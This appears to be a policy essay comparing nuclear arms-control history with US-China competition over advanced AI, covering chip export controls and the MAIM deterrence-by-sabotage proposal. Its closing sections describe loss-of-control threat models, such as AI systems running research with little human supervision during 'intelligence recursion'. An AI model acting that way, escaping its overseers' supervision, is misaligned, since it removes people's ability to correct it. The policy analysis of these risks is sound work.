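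The Soviet record is harder to interpret because fewer documents are available. According to Trachtenberg, the Soviet Union's greatest build-up of large counterforce weapons came after the ABM Treaty, although American officials had hoped that leaving cities undefended would make such weapons unnecessary. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the evidence on Soviet motives as limited and mixed, but says there is some reason to think that the leadership wanted a margin of superiority.

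Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that hiding and hardening weapons has become less reliable. They estimate that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a strongly protected missile silo rose from about 9% in 1985 to about 80% in 2017, and that the chance for American land-based missiles rose from about 54% to 74%. They also argue that better sensors have made mobile missiles and submarines easier to find, so a second-strike force that is secure in one decade may be vulnerable in the next.

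Their figures weaken Schelling's case for safety in numbers, in which an attacker needed more than 2,400 missiles to cut a force of 800 to 100. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target instead of 50%, firing one at each of the 800 silos leaves 160 missiles, and firing a second at 375 of those silos leaves 100. The attacker then needs 1,175 warheads, which a few hundred missiles could carry if each held several.

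Defenders of the nuclear-revolution thesis reply that governments bought these weapons but still acted as if they were deterred. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, White House staff studied a surprise attack on the Soviet long-range force, which was then very small. Nobody could promise that the attack would destroy every weapon, and John F. Kennedy didn't order it. A year later he had many times more long-range weapons than Nikita Khrushchev, but he still ended the Cuban crisis with a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

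This caution was reasonable. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the chance for each weapon is 95%, the chance of destroying all of them falls to about 0.6%. In practice the failures might be linked, since one planning mistake could save many weapons at once, but a leader can't test the plan beforehand.

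*Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), by the historian Francis Gavin, accepts parts of both arguments. He says that the nuclear-revolution school failed to predict important American policies, including nuclear strategy and efforts to stop the spread of the bomb, but was right that hardly any political goal would justify a nuclear war. That seems a fair reading. Fear of retaliation deterred the superpowers from using their weapons but did much less to stop them from building more, so a government's caution in a crisis is poor evidence that it will accept limits on its arsenal.

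### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain between rivals

The superpowers found it easier to limit other countries than to limit themselves. Both worked hard to prevent more states from getting nuclear weapons, although they might have welcomed the spread if such weapons made everyone cautious. A nuclear-armed ally could start a war that its patron didn't want, or stop taking orders.

Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was a central aim of American policy in its own right, alongside containing communism and opening up the world economy. Washington applied this policy to friends as well as enemies, because any new nuclear state could threaten Americans or limit what the United States could do abroad. In an essay for the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, he lists the policy's tools as treaties, security guarantees, sales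 of conventional weapons, export controls, sanctions and threats of force.

The wish to keep allies from building nuclear weapons may also explain why the United States pursued counterforce, the ability to destroy Soviet missiles before they were launched. West Germany had less reason to build a bomb if it believed that the United States would fight a nuclear war on its behalf, and this was easier to believe if the United States might be able to destroy most Soviet missiles first. Counterforce weapons may therefore have helped to keep West Germany from building a bomb, even though they look destabilising between the two superpowers.

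*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) explains why the two rivals had to cooperate. Most states would rather live without the bomb if their neighbours do the same, so they comply voluntarily. A few want it anyway, and somebody has to coerce them. If those few get it, their neighbours may reconsider.

An example with invented numbers shows why the system needs both joint enforcement and very few states that must be coerced. Suppose stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 8 units of effort to each superpower, and coercing one determined state takes 2. Coercing five such states would take 10 units, which is more than either superpower would accept alone, but each would contribute half. Coercing 20 would take 40 units, and even half of that is too much.

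Sharing the burden is only part of the reason to collude. If Washington alone put pressure on its allies, Moscow could exploit the resulting quarrels or keep arming its own allies. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or broke its rules. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

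To get the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States gave up a plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several allied countries. The Soviet Union accepted that American nuclear weapons would stay in West Germany under American control. The Soviet Union gained a West German promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States could expect to face fewer nuclear states. Both kept their existing arsenals.

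The cooperation continued after the signing. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes American and Soviet officials sharing sensitive intelligence, meeting regularly and working out rules for nuclear exports. In August 1977, Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Western governments pressured South Africa, and it didn't carry out the test.

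Historians disagree about why this cooperation began when it did. Coe and Vaynman emphasise the trouble that France and China caused their patrons after they got the bomb. Leopoldo Nuti isn't persuaded. In one of the reviews of this research that Maddux (2017) introduces in *Article Review Forum 68*, Nuti writes that the Soviet Union was worried mainly about Germany. He also points out that the United States had been willing to share some nuclear weapons with NATO allies in the 1950s. He argues that it changed course once Soviet missiles could reach American cities and a war that began in Europe might destroy them.

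If Nuti is right, shared danger would explain much of a case that proponents of the advantage view cite as support. Cameron combines the two views in *What History Can Teach*, arguing that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, partly because both feared that losing that dominance would make war between them more likely. Since arms control served both their interest in staying dominant and their interest in avoiding war, it is hard to tell how much each interest contributed.

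### Resentment and defection

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into those that may keep nuclear weapons and those that may not. The second group agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many states in that group think the nuclear states have broken that promise. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

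Critics argue that such an unequal system must eventually fail, because states will not respect a rule that its makers ignore. So far, more states have resented the system than have defied it. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. All four believed they faced serious military threats, which probably mattered more to them than unfairness. India objected loudly to the inequality, but it had also lost a war to China in 1962 and seen China test a bomb two years later.

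The enforcers' changing interests may threaten the system more than other members' resentment does. Washington tried to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan useful. Hal Brands recalls in his review for Maddux that Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, then said the United States still objected but would "set that aside for the time being". When prevention failed, American officials often settled for pressing new nuclear states to keep their weapons hidden and untested.

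Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, credit American policy with helping to slow the spread of nuclear weapons since 1945, but argue that the policy is becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a policy paper from January 2026, blames competition between the great powers for eroding the system that their cooperation once supported. Coe and Vaynman's argument predicts roughly this, because a superpower is unwilling to discipline a country that it wants on its side.

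### Chips as the new uranium

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, most of which American companies design, so the United States can try to limit AI's spread the way it limited nuclear materials. Washington began restricting sales of the best chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies then rented computing power from data centres in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

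On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and certain other countries. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

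According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. TechCrunch estimates that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed if a data centre later starts serving a restricted customer.

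The official reasons for the controls resemble those for non-proliferation. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that advanced AI could help users develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyber espionage and cyberattacks. It exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. It also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion of the controls, much as Washington once threatened countries that helped others build nuclear weapons.

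Other parts of the policy look more like a bid for advantage. The rule exempts American companies operating in the five listed countries if they report what they are doing, and it doesn't limit what American laboratories may build. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removes a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The government had said it would not enforce that control, but anyone chiefly worried about dangerous AI reaching terrorists would presumably want to control weights, because they are much easier to copy than chips.

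Neither aim explains why Washington sometimes loosens the rules. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider some chip sales to China case by case, instead of presuming, as before, that they would refuse them. The November rule came as Donald Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens technology restrictions before such meetings. It also says the Commerce Department was anxious to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

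Chip controls most likely serve both purposes, with bargaining and domestic politics also playing some part. Not selling chips is a limited form of self-interested restraint, since American companies give up revenue so that their country keeps its lead. But it isn't arms control, because China hasn't agreed to anything, even tacitly.

China's Commerce Ministry responded that the United States had stretched the idea of national security and abused export controls, and it promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said that the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion, and Chinese experts predicted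 that it would not stop their country's progress in AI. Global Times is state-run, so these are the replies that Beijing wanted to publicise.

Despite the chip rule, Trump and Xi agreed later that month on human involvement in military decisions, according to Scott Bessent. Bessent himself had pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report cited by Global Times.

The comparison between chip controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty fails because the controls target China, one of the two leading AI powers. The treaty worked largely because the two strongest states both belonged to it and could police weaker ones together. China can build its own chip industry and retaliate against American companies, and it has no reason to help with enforcement. The United States has to rely on countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where companies earn money by renting computing power to Chinese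 customers.

A closer parallel would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most dangerous AI away from everyone else. The MAIM proposal, for example, includes non-proliferation measures aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. Both governments would gain from such a deal, but both would have to give something up. Several Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of their models, and Beijing would have to stop them from doing so with the most capable ones. It might reasonably ask for access to American chips in return.

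## The view that states learn where their interest lies

Whether Washington or Beijing would accept such a bargain depends partly on how dangerous their leaders think advanced AI is. Leaders' views of a technology can change even if the technology stays the same, and according to the learning view, experts can help change them.

Missile defence is a good example. The case against it depends on a theory about how a rival will respond, and nobody can fully test that theory without a nuclear war, so leaders have to rely on models and arguments. In June 1967, Lyndon Johnson and his advisers urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty.

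### Simple and complex learning

Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguishes two kinds of learning. In simple learning, a government finds a better way to pursue the same goals. In complex learning, it sees that its goals conflict and changes its priorities.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, a lasting lead over its rival at 10, and an arms race that produces no lead at −5. If racing produces a lead with probability q, its expected value is 10q − 5(1 − q), or 15q − 5. The government should race if q exceeds 8/15, or about 53%. Engineers who persuade it that q is 40% instead of 60% would change its policy without changing its aims. But suppose its leaders come to think that a rival who has fallen behind would be frightened and dangerous, so they value a lead at only 4. The expected value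 of racing is then 9q − 5, and they should race only if q exceeds 8/9, or about 89%. This is closer to complex learning, because the leaders now value a lead less.

Nye compared five areas of US-Soviet nuclear relations and found different degrees of learning in each.

| Area | What the two governments had to learn | Examples of what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | A large nuclear war would ruin both countries | Caution in crises, but continued military planning for victory |
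| Control | Accidents or disobedient officers could start a war | The 1963 hotline; electronic locks on weapons |
| Proliferation | Helping allies get the bomb could backfire | The Non-Proliferation Treaty; export rules |
| Arms-race stability | Defences could provoke more missiles | The ABM Treaty |
| Force structure | Some missiles tempt their owner to strike first | Little agreement about which ones |

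Rivals can also learn from each other without wanting to cooperate. Nye reports that the US Air Force became more willing to base missiles on trains after watching the Soviet Union do it. Such learning may make an arms race more efficient.

The word "learning" is a little misleading because it suggests that the new belief is true, and governments also learn false lessons. States also do not learn as people do, since officials who have changed their minds may lose their jobs. Nye accepts that shifts in political power help determine whose learning matters.

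### How American strategists sold arms control

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the ABM Treaty to an American epistemic community, a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. Many of its members had worked in wartime laboratories or at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter's studies in the 1950s drew attention to how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. Jerome Wiesner, who later became John F. Kennedy's science adviser, directed the staff of a government study of civil defence in 1957. The study convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war.

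These experts disagreed about why states fight. Adler describes one group that blamed clashing national interests and another that blamed the weapons themselves, but both supported the same short-term measures. They drafted negotiating positions, helped to persuade Congress, and proposed ways to verify a treaty and conditions for leaving it.

Soldiers were harder to persuade of the theory. Most senior American officers found it odd because it seemed to imply that perhaps they should not even aim at Soviet forces. Soviet officials were not easily persuaded either. At the 1958 Geneva talks on surprise attack, Western delegates often said they should be able to convince the Eastern side by logical argument, but the talks ended without agreement.

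Scientists had more success in private. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs to discuss nuclear dangers. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes conversations in 1964 in which American scientists argued that missile interceptors would not stop a determined attacker and would stimulate an arms race. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit interceptors. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government.

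The political scientist Matthew Evangelista examines these contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been very sceptical of the American argument in January 1964, but to have warmed to it later that year after further informal meetings. Soviet participants knew people close to the leadership, and Soviet leaders later used the scientists' reasoning in their statements.

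It is harder to show that the scientists changed the Soviet decision. Little evidence survives of the advice that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, received. He wanted an agreement with Washington for other reasons, and may have concluded that Soviet interceptors wouldn't work, in which case he gave up very little. American negotiators could also have explained the theory themselves. The scientists probably made agreement easier by giving Soviet leaders a respectable reason to accept limits, but the case doesn't show that they could have persuaded those leaders to give up a weapon they thought would work.

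### Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

The change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev was much larger. Earlier Soviet leaders also wanted to avoid nuclear war, but most trusted military strength to prevent it, and Soviet officers disagreed about whether anyone could win. Nye quotes General Talenskii, who wrote in 1965 that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than treating nuclear war as an instrument of politics. A lieutenant colonel named Rybkin warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament". American hawks thought Rybkin's view was the one that mattered. *The Nitze Scenario* recounts how Paul Nitze, a veteran American defence official, argued in 1976 that Moscow did not regard nuclear war as unthinkable and cited its careful civil defence planning.

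In practice Brezhnev's government tried to match all its potential enemies combined. From 1976 it deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Two years later Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side should have any such missiles. Moscow refused and walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983.

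Gorbachev became leader in March 1985 with few fixed ideas about strategy and a strong wish to reform the economy. He replaced Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister for 28 years, with Eduard Shevardnadze, who had almost no diplomatic experience. He also listened to people his predecessors had mostly ignored, such as Georgy Arbatov, the head of a Moscow institute that studied the United States. Arbatov had served on an international commission, led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, whose 1982 report argued that neither side could be secure unless the other was too. In February 1986 Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress that security between the two superpowers could only be mutual.

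The Soviet physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev argued that countering Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would cost Moscow far less than building its own. Velikhov also helped arrange for American scientists to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in 1986, which showed that foreigners could monitor a test ban on Soviet soil. Evangelista's article *The paradox of state strength* credits an international community of disarmament advocates with considerable influence on Soviet policy towards nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s.

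The dispute over the shield held up the INF Treaty because Gorbachev had made the treaty conditional on limits to the shield. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he and Reagan came close to agreeing to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe as part of much deeper cuts, but Reagan would not confine work on the shield to laboratories. The following February the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, told a conference in Moscow that other agreements should not have to wait for one on the shield. Two weeks later Gorbachev offered a separate treaty. Several of Gorbachev's colleagues had also wanted one, so the timing doesn't prove that Sakharov persuaded him.

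Gorbachev kept making concessions. He had already stopped insisting that British and French weapons count towards the total. In 1987 he also agreed to eliminate shorter-range missiles, including one that his generals said fell below the treaty's range limit, and then gave up the SS-20s he had wanted to keep in Asia. He and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987.

Over the next three and a half years the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The gap in warheads was larger, because each SS-20 carried three. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and could visit former bases at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Each side could also keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. Earlier Soviet leaders had usually dismissed such inspections as spying. The treaty lasted until 2019.

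### Did Gorbachev learn, or run out of money?

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline explains most of this change. Soviet growth had slowed badly, and estimates often put military spending at 15% to 20% of national output. The Soviet Union was also falling behind in computers and other new technology. Even fairly conservative officials could see that the country had to compete less, so new ideas may have served mainly to justify a retreat that had become unavoidable.

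Decline explains well why Soviet leaders wanted a new policy, but it explains less about the policy they chose. Growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and Brezhnev had responded by deploying the SS-20. The INF Treaty saved little money, since Moscow had already paid for most of the missiles and then had to pay to destroy them. American intelligence estimated that Soviet military spending kept growing until about 1988. Robert English, a historian of Soviet reformers, replied to Brooks and Wohlforth that a different leader could have responded to the same decline with more repression at home and continued confrontation abroad.

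NATO's missiles are another possible explanation. A Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, which might not leave Soviet leaders time to respond. Gorbachev removed that danger by giving up missiles he could spare, since Soviet long-range missiles could still hit Europe. On this reading, he learned only that the SS-20 had been a bad investment, which is simple learning.

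That probably explains the decision to trade the missiles. It doesn't easily explain why Gorbachev accepted such unequal cuts and intrusive inspections, or why he announced in December 1988 that he would withdraw large numbers of troops and tanks from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return. These decisions make more sense if he had come to believe that frightening the West made his own country less safe. Economic trouble probably made some retreat attractive, and Gorbachev's beliefs probably made it faster and more cooperative.

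The main difficulty in repeating this success is that Soviet policy changed mostly because the country got a new leader. Arbatov and Velikhov had held senior posts for years without persuading Brezhnev to adopt views like Gorbachev's.

### The nuclear taboo

Ideas may also restrain governments by making some acts seem wrong. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argues that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 partly because a moral prohibition developed against using them first. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, still hoped to break down this taboo and treat nuclear weapons like any others. Tannenwald finds that by the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders hardly considered using them, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. She credits protest movements and non-nuclear states with much of the change.

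The rival explanation is prudence. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), describes a weaker custom that leaders follow largely because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. Conventional weapons were also enough to defeat Iraq. Prudence can have motives other than fear of retaliation. Nye cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought American caution might owe more to officials' "moral and public relations-sensibilities" than to fear of escalation.

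These motives are hard to separate using historical cases, because leaders have rarely faced a situation in which a nuclear weapon would clearly have worked better and no one could have retaliated. Researchers can describe such a situation in a survey. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of several hundred Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a remote site in Syria. The United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied the chance that the conventional attack would succeed.

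| Chance of success, nuclear attack | Chance of success, conventional attack | Share who preferred the nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | about 19% |
| 90% | 70% | about 39% |
| 90% | 45% | about 51% |

When the two attacks were equally effective, about four in five respondents preferred the conventional one, so most had some aversion to nuclear weapons. But many set that aversion aside when the nuclear attack was more effective. People who rejected the nuclear option often worried about the precedent it would set, which seems closer to prudence than to a taboo.

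*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017), a survey of nearly 800 Americans, used a harsher scenario. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, starting a war. The president can invade, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by bombing Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. About 56% preferred a nuclear attack on Mashhad that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still preferred it when the expected deaths rose to two million. Nearly 60% said they would approve of the attack that killed two million if the president ordered it. Support for a conventional attack that killed 100,000 was about 67%, only about 11 percentage points higher than for the nuclear attack with the same death toll.

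Later studies have mostly confirmed that the public's aversion is conditional. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), and found substantial support in all four countries for nuclear strikes when the strikes were more effective. But Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran study in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found that support fell when they asked people to think about the ethics or legality of killing civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells reported in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack also reduced support.

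These results seriously weaken the claim that ordinary Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. They do less to weaken Tannenwald's claim about leaders, who have better information and would have to live with the decision. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined old records of US government war games and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But players in a war game know that nobody will die if they are wrong. If the reluctance lies mainly with leaders, it is less secure, because a president who didn't share it could probably win public support for a nuclear strike.

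### Experts between Washington and Beijing

If states learn where their interest lies, contacts between American and Chinese AI experts are clearly important. Maas argues in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* that organised expert communities can help bring about arms control. Several groups now organise such contacts. The National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit, runs unofficial, or Track Two, meetings. The Brookings talks have included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which met in Shanghai in July 2025, bring together leading scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

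Some of these people have access to decision-makers. Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work. Sarah Beran, the National Committee's incoming president, was the top China official on Joe Biden's National Security Council. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she recalls that after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used Track Two meetings to test ideas for resuming them, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, says years of such meetings made possible Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

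Both speakers took part in the talks, so they may overrate the talks' value. Still, the 2024 statement resembles the ABM Treaty in that experts brought leaders a narrow proposal that required them to give up little. Neither government seems to have wanted to let a computer launch its missiles. Limits on building advanced AI would require both to give up much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He thinks that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, but that the modest results of the September summit may be near the limit of what relations now allow.

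*Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) points out that AI specialists have closer commercial ties than nuclear scientists on government programmes had, which may distort what they say about safety. A Chinese official who hears an American researcher call for restraint might reasonably wonder who would profit from it.

Governments can also use talks on shared danger to seek an advantage. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' argument that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. At the first official talks in 2024, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, according to *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024).

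The new official dialogue at least gives experts somewhere to send their ideas. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Scott Bessent told the National Committee in November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges might gradually give both governments a similar picture of the risks, but officials could also share testing methods and still disagree completely about whether to slow down.

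Evangelista's work on the Soviet Union suggests that the two political systems would respond to expert advice differently. A centralised state gives outsiders few opportunities to influence policy, but its leader can change policy quickly once persuaded. Outsiders have many opportunities in Washington, but their successes are less certain to last. For example, McNamara credits experts with helping to bring about Biden's binding safety rules for AI companies in October 2023, but Donald Trump revoked the order that established them on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

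## How these views are applied to advanced AI

Experts disagree about what Washington and Beijing should do. Some want rivals to threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects, and others want a treaty against building superintelligence. A third group wants each country to become very hard to attack, and a fourth wants the United States to stay far enough ahead to set the terms. Staying ahead is the advantage view applied to AI. The other three proposals appeal to shared danger, though they differ on its source. Much of the disagreement stems from different guesses about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive and who would see it coming.

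### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that rivals could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They called this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Their wider plan included keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive.

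Suppose state A is close to building superintelligence and state B is not. If A keeps control of the system, it may soon have weapons that B can't match, perhaps including a way to stop B's nuclear retaliation. If A loses control of the system, B is also in danger. B therefore has a reason to disrupt A's project in either case, and A's promises of peaceful use won't reassure B. If A understands this, it will expect a dash for dominance to end in the loss of its project. It would do better to go slowly and let B see what it is doing.

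Supporters of MAIM worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a country that achieved this might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It would also be supervising its systems least when they were changing fastest.

For the threat to work, B must be able to see roughly how far A's project has got, have some means of disrupting it, and recognise when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think that the most advanced projects are exposed for now, because they need enormous data centres that are difficult to hide or bury, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They want governments to keep AI projects exposed by not protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. They also want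 rivals to discuss which activities would provoke a response, agree on a ladder of responses that starts with mild ones, and gradually replace spying with inspection. They regard MAIM as a way to get through some dangerous years until states have something more reliable.

Deterrence also depends on the speed of progress. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, reviews the debate from the perspective of a China that is behind the United States. He points out that China might not notice a very sudden advance in time to respond. If progress is very slow, no country may ever get far enough ahead to be worth sabotaging. He thinks an advance over months or years would probably give China both a reason to act and time to do so.

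Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how MAIM could easily fail even if each step is more likely than not. The steps also affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects fierce retaliation. If Washington were sure that China would act and that it would itself back down, it might decide not to race at all, and deterrence would have worked without any sabotage.

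### Would the threat work, and would it be safe?

Three RAND researchers responded within weeks with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which assessed the plan as a whole and concentrated on MAIM. In February 2026, Mazarr returned to their objections and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

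Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can start small and become more severe if the rival continues. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because delaying one leading project is much easier than destroying a whole industry. But the rival will recover from a delay and be better prepared next time. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas China does, so the comparison is weak evidence that the United States would attack China.

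Even a credible threat might not deter. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the project, so it may as well try. Suppose that winning the race is worth W, that sabotage stops the project with probability p, and that it does extra damage D to the state that raced. Leaving aside what the project costs, racing is worth (1 − p)W − pD. If not racing is worth nothing, the threat deters only when:

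p > W / (W + D)

Sabotage must have more than a 91% chance of succeeding if D is a tenth of W, and more than a 50% chance if D equals W. The threat therefore works better if it involves damage far beyond the project, but a government would be more reluctant to carry out such an attack because it could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival races anyway. That rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might avoid the research methods that alarm others most. They add that if it protected everything and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. This last claim is doubtful, because a state whose rivals have announced that they may sabotage its laboratories has an innocent reason to protect them. Its rivals could easily mistake fear for aggression, as in other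 security dilemmas.

Critics also say that nobody would know when to act. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence had. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that worries chiefly about losing control of AI, concludes in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal doesn't yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated trigger and a credible response. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that governments would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than supporters of MAIM admit.

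In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja offer intelligence recursion as a red line, but argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example: Russian pilots flying near NATO territory don't know exactly what would get them shot down.

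These examples are less helpful than they look, because in each the victim would know that something had happened. A blackout is obvious, and radar can follow an aircraft. AI systems might take over more and more of a laboratory's research without anyone outside noticing, and even a well-informed spy might struggle to say when the research had stopped depending on people. A government can benefit from being vague about how it will respond, but it still needs to know what its rival has done.

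The RAND researchers' most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. If one state reaches superintelligence before its rival acts, it may be able to block the rival's attack, so the rival has to move early and on uncertain evidence. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with what Mazarr and his colleagues called "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Schelling likewise calculated that the greater the advantage of a surprise attack, the less suspicion is needed to start a war.

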